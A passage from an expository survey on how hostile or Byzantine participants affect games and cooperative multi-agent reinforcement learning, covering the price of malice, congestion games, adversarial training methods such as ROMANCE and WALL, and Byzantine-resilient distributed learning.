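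Moscibroda and colleagues worked out their measure for a game about computer viruses. *On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed Systems* (Schmid, 2007), a set of slides on the same work, describes the rules. Computers sit on a grid, and each owner either pays 1 for protection or risks infection. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads between unprotected neighbors. Each infected owner loses an amount L. Hostile owners claim to be protected but aren't.

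In a grid of 100 by 100 computers with L = 100, a computer in a connected group of m unprotected computers is infected with probability m/10,000, which costs its owner m/100 on average. Going without protection is therefore worthwhile in groups of up to 100. In one equilibrium, the owners in every second column protect their computers and the others do not. Every owner then has an expected cost of 1, for a total of 10,000.

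If hostile owners are in the same row of consecutive "protected" columns, each one joins two open columns into a single group without the other owners knowing.

| Hostile owners | Largest open group | Total expected cost to the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 201 | 10,201 |
| 5 | 605 | 13,025 |
| 10 | 1,110 | 21,100 |
| 20 | 2,120 | 52,400 |

Twenty hostile owners, or 0.2% of the total, multiply the others' costs by more than five. The harm grows roughly with the square of their number because a larger group is more likely to catch the virus and has more members to infect. This agrees with the general formula in *A Review of The Price of Malice and the Price of Anarchy* (Dabrowski, 2006). For b hostile players and s selfish players who are unaware of them, the price of malice is 1 + b²/L + b³/(sL), up to a constant factor, as long as b is less than about L/2.

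### When fear helps

A hostile player can lower costs if the other players know that one is present. Suppose the owners know that one of them is hostile, but not which one, and each wants to limit their worst possible loss. They will no longer accept open groups of 100, because a hostile neighbor could connect two such groups and double the expected loss.

They could instead protect one extra computer near the middle of each open column, a row higher in one column than in the next, which leaves groups of 49 or 50. Even after the hostile owner joins two of these groups, the combined group has only 100 members. The total cost is then at most about 7,550, a quarter less than when nobody was afraid. Owners could also settle on arrangements that cost almost as much as before, so fear makes the improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it. Schmid calls the gain the *fear factor*, and Dabrowski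 gives a proven upper limit of 48/√π, or about 27, for this game.

*Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) gives an example with three drivers and six roads, where the delay on each road equals the number of drivers using it. Each driver has a direct route of two roads, and no two direct routes overlap. Each can also take a detour over three roads from the other drivers' direct routes, or drive over all six roads. If all go direct, each driver's delay is 2. If all take their detours, each driver's delay is 5, and nobody gains by switching, because the direct route would also take 5.

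Now suppose each driver is hostile with probability p. A hostile driver uses all six roads to slow the others as much as possible. This adds more expected delay to a detour, which has three roads, than to a direct route, which has two. If all other drivers still take the detours when they are selfish, the expected delay is 5 + 4p on a detour and 5 + p on a direct route. All selfish drivers therefore go direct, and their expected delay falls to 2 + 4p. With a 10% chance of hostility, that is 2.4 instead of 5.

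The improvement comes entirely from removing a bad equilibrium that was only just stable. A planner could have achieved a delay of 2 without any hostile drivers by telling the three drivers to go direct.

Hostile drivers generally make such games worse. Gairing proved that when delays are linear and all players are equally likely to be hostile, the worst-case price of malice grows in proportion to the expected number of hostile players. With ten expected, the average delay of the others is between 12 and about 15 times the optimum in the worst case, compared with at most 2.5 times when there are none. The 2.5 limit is higher than the 4/3 for large crowds because each player here noticeably affects the traffic.

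### Hostile drivers on Pigou's roads

In Pigou's network, a hostile driver does no more harm than a selfish one. A driver on the long road delays nobody, so a hostile driver has to take the short road to do damage, and a selfish driver would take that road anyway.

Chakrabarty and colleagues proved that the same holds for any number of parallel roads with linear delays. In their model, a hostile player directs a share of the traffic and tries to slow down the rest, while a planner directs the rest and tries to keep its travel time low. The hostile player's best strategy is to choose roads as selfish drivers would. If the planner keeps its traffic in the original proportions, that traffic's average travel time rises by at most half the hostile share.

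| Hostile share | Average time for the others on Pigou's roads | Increase | Highest possible increase on parallel roads with linear delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0 min | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 46.5 min | 3.3% | 5% |
| 25% | 48.8 min | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 52.5 min | 16.7% | 25% |

These times differ from those in the earlier tables for selfish drivers because the planner now gives no weight to the defectors' travel times. Its best choice on Pigou's roads is then to keep the original split.

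The equivalence disappears if the network gains a single extra route. Suppose there are ten parallel roads, and each takes x hours when a share x of all drivers use it. If drivers split evenly, everyone needs six minutes. Now suppose the extra route runs over all ten roads in turn and takes an hour. If ten percent of drivers were selfish, they would ignore it, and everyone would still need six minutes. If ten percent were hostile, they would all take it, adding a tenth of the total traffic to every road. The others would then need 11.4 minutes, and rerouting them wouldn't help because all ten roads are equally slow. With a hundred roads, their travel time would be almost 11 times as long as it would be without hostile drivers. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that the harm in such networks grows with the number of roads.

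The result for parallel roads also assumes that hostile drivers only choose routes, so it doesn't cover false crash reports.

### When the planner does not know how many defect

Planners rarely know the number of defectors, but they may be able to put an upper limit on it. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) assumes that ordinary players know only their own type and the maximum numbers of selfish and faulty players, while Byzantine players and members of a selfish coalition know everyone's type.

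A (k,t)-robust plan still holds if fewer than k participants collude and fewer than t are faulty. Beyond those limits, it may give no protection at all. A system of 100 computers that can agree despite 33 traitors may fail with 34.

Under Eliaz's rules, even overestimating the number of faulty players can cause trouble. In the example of seven players and a prize, if the players become sure that at most one of them is faulty, a false agreement becomes stable, because one faulty player and one honest objector are too few to overturn it. The truthful equilibrium still exists, but it is no longer the only one. Eliaz left open whether some other set of rules would work for every number of faulty players up to the limit.

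On parallel roads, the planner does not need to estimate how many drivers will be hostile. If each compliant driver follows the original proportions, the loss grows gradually with the number of hostile drivers. On Pigou's roads, this guarantee also covers selfish drivers. Of the three guarantees, only this one weakens smoothly, but it depends on the road layout and on linear delays.

*Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) studies computer networks in which some owners are hostile and the others choose their own protection. By choosing well which computers to connect, a designer can fully make up for the lack of central control over protection.

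## What does training against hostile participants cost?

On parallel roads, a planner can limit the harm from hostile drivers by keeping its original split of traffic. Few planners have such a simple rule, so most would have to learn to cope with hostile participants, usually by training against them in simulation. Researchers disagree about whether to train a planner for the worst defectors or the likely ones.

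### The worst case and the likely case

Write π for the planner's *policy*, the rule that turns what it observes into actions. Suppose that an adversary can take over any group B of up to k of the n participants and choose their actions by some rule σ. A planner that trains for the worst case looks for

max over π of [ min over B and σ of E(R) ],

where E(R) is the average total reward when the members of B follow σ and everyone else follows π. A planner that trains for the likely case weights each possible group B by its probability, including the case where nobody is hostile.

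The two aims can lead to different choices. In this invented example, a planner chooses between three policies. The trusting policy relies on every participant, the guarded policy relies on none, and the checking policy watches how participants behave before deciding whom to rely on. The last four columns show the average score for different probabilities that one participant is hostile.

| Policy | Nobody hostile | One hostile | 5% chance | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
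|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 100 | 20 | 96 | 84 | 60 | 36 |
| Checking | 94 | 64 | 92.5 | 88 | 79 | 70 |
| Guarded | 80 | 70 | 79.5 | 78 | 75 | 72 |

Training for the worst case always produces the guarded policy, because its score of 70 is the highest any policy gets with a hostile participant. The trusting policy has the best average score when the chance of a hostile participant is below 12%, the checking policy between 12% and 70%, and the guarded policy only above 70%. Without the checking policy, the planner should switch from trusting to guarded at about 29%.

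In a large group, these thresholds are easier to reach than they look. If each of 100 participants has an independent 1% chance of being hostile, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. But one hostile participant may do less harm in a large group than in a small one.

### How planner and adversary train together

In *adversarial training*, the planner and the adversary take turns learning:

1. The planner first learns to cooperate with a team that does what it should.
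2. The designer freezes the planner and rewards the adversary for every point the team loses. The adversary learns whom to take over, when, and what to make them do.
3. The designer freezes the adversary and trains the planner against it.
4. The two repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither improves much.

Training against hostile participants can produce a planner that never relies on cooperation. El Mir and colleagues used a Stag Hunt in which catching the stag takes all four hunters. If an adversary controlled one hunter in every training game and always chose hare, the others would learn to hunt hare too. That is the right choice in those games, but four honest hunters who all hunt hare earn 3 points each instead of 10.

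An adversary that is too strong can prevent learning altogether. M3DDPG, a 2019 method, trained each agent to prepare for all its teammates acting against it at once, but allowed each teammate to deviate only slightly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* that teams trained this way failed to learn to cooperate when larger deviations were allowed. Later methods therefore restrict the adversary, vary it, or leave it out of some training games.

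### Varied attackers with a limited budget

*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ROMANCE, which trains a team against a changing collection of attackers. Each attacker is a program that picks a team member and a moment, then forces the action that member rates worst. An attacker can do this only four to eight times, depending on the game.

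The attackers earn points for lowering the team's score and for behaving differently from one another. The program keeps an archive of them and sends the stronger ones against the team more often. A new attacker enters the archive if it differs enough from every attacker already there. The archive also holds some older attackers, so the team is less likely to lose the ability to deal with them.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on six StarCraft II battles, with teams of three to ten soldiers. They compared it with ordinary training and with RARL, an older method that trains against a single adversary. The table shows the share of battles won, averaged over the six. The attackers in the last column come from separate runs of ROMANCE, so no team had met them in training.

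| Training | No interference | Random interference | Trained attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 75% | 32% |
| Single adversary (RARL) | 87% | 69% | 58% |
| ROMANCE | 96% | 83% | 83% |

Training against a single adversary lowered performance in normal conditions by eight percentage points. It also left the team worse at handling random interference than ordinary training, so a planner that prepares for sabotage may cope less well with mistakes. Some of the loss probably comes from failed training runs, since RARL's margin of error in one battle was more than 27 points. ROMANCE showed no loss on average, although it did significantly worse than ordinary training in one battle and significantly better in another.

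Yuan and colleagues also tested teams against attackers that interfered more often than in training. They measured how performance degraded in one battle with five soldiers on each side, for which the teams had trained against eight forced actions.

| Forced actions per battle | Ordinary training | Single adversary | ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59% | 73% | 90% |
| 8 | 27% | 56% | 82% |
| 10 | 12% | 38% | 67% |
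| 12 | 6% | 26% | 49% |
| 14 | 3% | 19% | 42% |

The performance of the team trained with ROMANCE declines gradually beyond eight forced actions. That is reassuring for a planner who has to guess how much hostility to expect, since the game-theoretic guarantees may not apply at all once the number of defectors exceeds the limit.

### Working out who is hostile

The checking policy in the invented example did well at most probabilities because it could treat honest and hostile participants differently. Li, Guo and colleagues built a planner of this kind by treating the problem as a *Bayesian game*, in which each player is randomly assigned a hidden type, here honest or hostile, that the others have to reason about.

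Half of the training games had no hostile agent and the other half had exactly one. In a team of four, an honest agent therefore starts with a 57% chance that all its teammates are honest and a 14% chance that any particular one is hostile. A small network updates these probabilities as the agent observes the game, which it can learn to do because the designer knows during training who is hostile. The agent then chooses its actions using both its observations and these probabilities.

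The simplest of the three test games shows why a player's beliefs about its partner matter. In each of 100 rounds, two players each make a choice. In one situation they score if the choices match, and in the other if they differ. Two honest players can learn to score every time. Against a hostile partner, a player's best strategy is to choose at random, which scores in about 50 rounds. A player who always chose at random would be safe, but would score no better with an honest partner.

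The other two games were a food-gathering task for four agents and a StarCraft battle of four soldiers against three. With one agent controlled by an adversary trained to do as much harm as possible, the teams scored close to the maximum possible under attack in all three games, and did as well as teams that knew from the start which agent was hostile. With no adversary, they scored about the same as teams with ordinary training.

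During training, Li, Guo and colleagues saved versions of the team that had become more robust without cooperating less well, but the setup helped. Three honest soldiers could still win the battle, so the team could ignore the fourth. The hostile soldier could not shoot its teammates, and in the food-gathering game the researchers switched off collisions so that agents couldn't block one another. At a junction where cars book their paths, a hostile car could directly harm or block the others.

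Inferring other agents' types also takes time. Li, Guo and colleagues proved that acting on updated beliefs is at least as good as acting on the starting probabilities, but only in the limit of an infinitely long game. They also assumed that an agent's type never changes during a game. If an agent behaves well until the decisive moment, the others have no earlier evidence that it is hostile.

### Attackers that work together

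ROMANCE's attackers interfere with one agent at a time, so its teammates can help it. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attacker that also interferes with the teammates who help. It disrupts one randomly chosen agent and then, for the next three steps, the agents that change their behavior most in response. It does this once or twice per battle, when it predicts the attack will do the most damage.

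They trained teams against this attacker, a method they call WALL, and tested them on the same six StarCraft battles. The table also includes a team trained only with random interference. Figures are average shares of battles won.

| Training | No interference | Random interference | ROMANCE's attackers | Coordinated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random interference | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
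| Single adversary (RARL) | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

WALL gave the best protection against every kind of interference, even outperforming ROMANCE against ROMANCE's own attackers, and it did not reduce performance in normal conditions. The loss from adversarial training therefore depends heavily on the adversary, and in these games training against a better one eliminated it.

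Training against random interference also did not reduce the team's performance in normal conditions, and it protected the team against the coordinated attacker about as well as ROMANCE did. A designer who lacks the resources to train elaborate adversaries could start with random interference.

These tests are not well suited to measuring a small loss in performance. Ordinary teams win nearly every battle, and a win counts the same whether one soldier survives or all of them do. The interference is also brief, whereas a hostile driver might misbehave for the whole trip.

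Adding hostile participants did not always improve training. In the battle with eight soldiers, the team became most robust when the attacker targeted three rescuers, and it learned less well when the attacker targeted four. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with ROMANCE and WALL.

### Protection against one problem may not help with another

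Games like these cover a narrow range of problems. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks involving robot hands, small drones, traffic control and power-grid voltage. They tested 13 kinds of disturbance to the agents' observations, the agents' actions or the environment. Some affected every agent slightly and others affected one agent more strongly.

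Researchers often confuse robustness with resilience, but a team can have either without the other. *Robustness* is how well a team performs while a disturbance continues. *Resilience* is how well it recovers from the state the disturbance leaves behind. At a junction blocked by a broken-down car, robustness would be how much traffic gets through while the car is there, and resilience would be how quickly the queues clear once it is towed away.

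Under mild disturbances, teams that cooperated better were also more robust and more resilient, but the link weakened as the disturbances grew. So a designer who trains only for good teamwork also gets some protection against small errors, but shouldn't count on it against a determined adversary.

Robustness to one disturbance also didn't carry over to another. A team that coped with small errors in everyone's actions could fail when a single agent saw false information. A designer therefore has to decide which kinds of interference matter, because "hostile" is too vague a target for training.

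Better choices of ordinary training settings, such as how fast the agents learn and whether they share one network, improved cooperation by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average, without any change to the learning method. Methods designed for robustness gained even more from the same settings. Some of the performance apparently lost to caution may therefore be due to poor settings, and designers should tune them before accepting worse performance in normal conditions. But tuning for cooperation alone sometimes reduced robustness and resilience substantially, so designers should measure all three.

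### Hostile participants who wait

A designer can make a simulated adversary do as much harm as possible, but a real one may hold back until later. In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, Sun and Wang (August 2026) study a planner that learns while in use. A fixed group of participants, whose identities the planner doesn't know, can replace their assigned actions with others. The planner sees its own instructions, the reward and the resulting situation, but not who deviated or how.

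The planner wants a policy whose worst-case reward is as high as possible. Call the best achievable worst-case reward the best guarantee. The planner's shortfall then splits into two parts:

best guarantee − policy's worst case = (best guarantee − actual reward) + (actual reward − policy's worst case).

The planner can learn to shrink the first part, but the second depends on what the hostile participants could have done and didn't. Suppose two plans each earn 50 points a day. In one scenario, the hostile participants could reduce only plan A to zero, and in another, only plan B. While they behave well, the planner's records are identical in both scenarios. The best guarantee is 50 points a day in each, but the planner can't tell which plan provides it. Whichever plans it chooses, its worst-case shortfall averages at least 25 points a day in one of the two scenarios, even though it earns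 50 every day.

Sun and Wang proved that no learning method can avoid this problem, because a plan can have a good record and still be unsafe. If the hostile participants do their worst from the start, the second part of Sun and Wang's upper limit on the planner's average shortfall is zero, and the shortfall shrinks towards zero. Halving the limit then takes roughly four times as many rounds. The planner never has to identify the hostile participants, but the limit also grows with the square root of the number of possible joint actions, which is nearly ten million for ten participants with five choices each.

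They also found that the planner gains nothing by randomizing its instructions if hostile participants see the plan before they act. If hostile participants don't see it first, randomizing can be essential, as in the game of matching choices. A planner that announces everyone's instructions in advance loses this protection.

### Faults during training

In ROMANCE, WALL and the Bayesian game, the designer controls the training and introduces hostile behavior on purpose, to protect the system once it is in use. Practicing against hostile teammates doesn't protect against someone corrupting the training itself with false data. A navigation service that learns from drivers' reports faces this risk, and so do robots that learn together by exchanging messages.

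When agents learn without a central trainer, each one usually sees only its own costs, so they share estimates with their neighbors to find out what is best for the team. Lee and Panagou note in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (April 2026) that agents generally can't learn the exact optimum if some of them are Byzantine, because an agent that lies about its private costs looks the same as an honest one with unusual costs. Earlier methods discard the most extreme estimates and end up near the optimum, though not necessarily at it.

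Lee and Panagou get an exact result by assuming that every agent is honest and only the links between them are unreliable. If an attacker can corrupt up to F links in each round of messages, the agents proceed as follows:

1. Each agent sends its estimate to its neighbors.
2. The neighbors pass on what they received.
3. An agent accepts an estimate only if at least 3F + 1 identical copies of it arrive.
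4. It combines the accepted estimates with its own costs and updates its own estimate.

With one corrupted link, an agent needs four matching copies. The agents then learn the same values as they would without an attack, but they have to send more messages. An agent with ten neighbors sends ten numbers in the first round and up to 100 in the second. The network also needs enough connections to supply all the copies.

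*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, September 2026) extends the approach to agents that approximate their estimates with a formula instead of storing a separate estimate for every situation, which suits larger problems. The proof covers linear formulas, and the paper also demonstrates the method with nonlinear formulas on robots that have to move in formation. Neither this version nor the earlier one protects against a participant that is itself hostile.

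*Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2026) does allow for hostile agents, but in a simpler problem. Several agents repeatedly choose among the same options, whose average payoffs they don't know, and share their results with neighbors. An agent that expects up to a share α of its neighbors to be hostile ignores the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. This works for any α below one half. The limit is higher than the one third for Byzantine agreement because the agents need good estimates but don't have to reach the same decision.

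Their upper limit on the reward an agent loses while learning contains the factor 1/(1 − 2α). This factor comes from preparing for hostile neighbors, and it remains even if all the agent's neighbors turn out to be honest.

| Share of hostile neighbors the agent prepares for | Factor |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.25 |
| 25% | 2 |
| 40% | 5 |
| 45% | 10 |

In a group of ten, sharing results cuts the limit on an agent's loss to roughly a tenth of what it would be if the agent learned alone, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the agent prepares for a quarter of its neighbors to be hostile, the limit rises to a fifth. If it prepares for 45%, the limit is no better than for an agent that learns alone.
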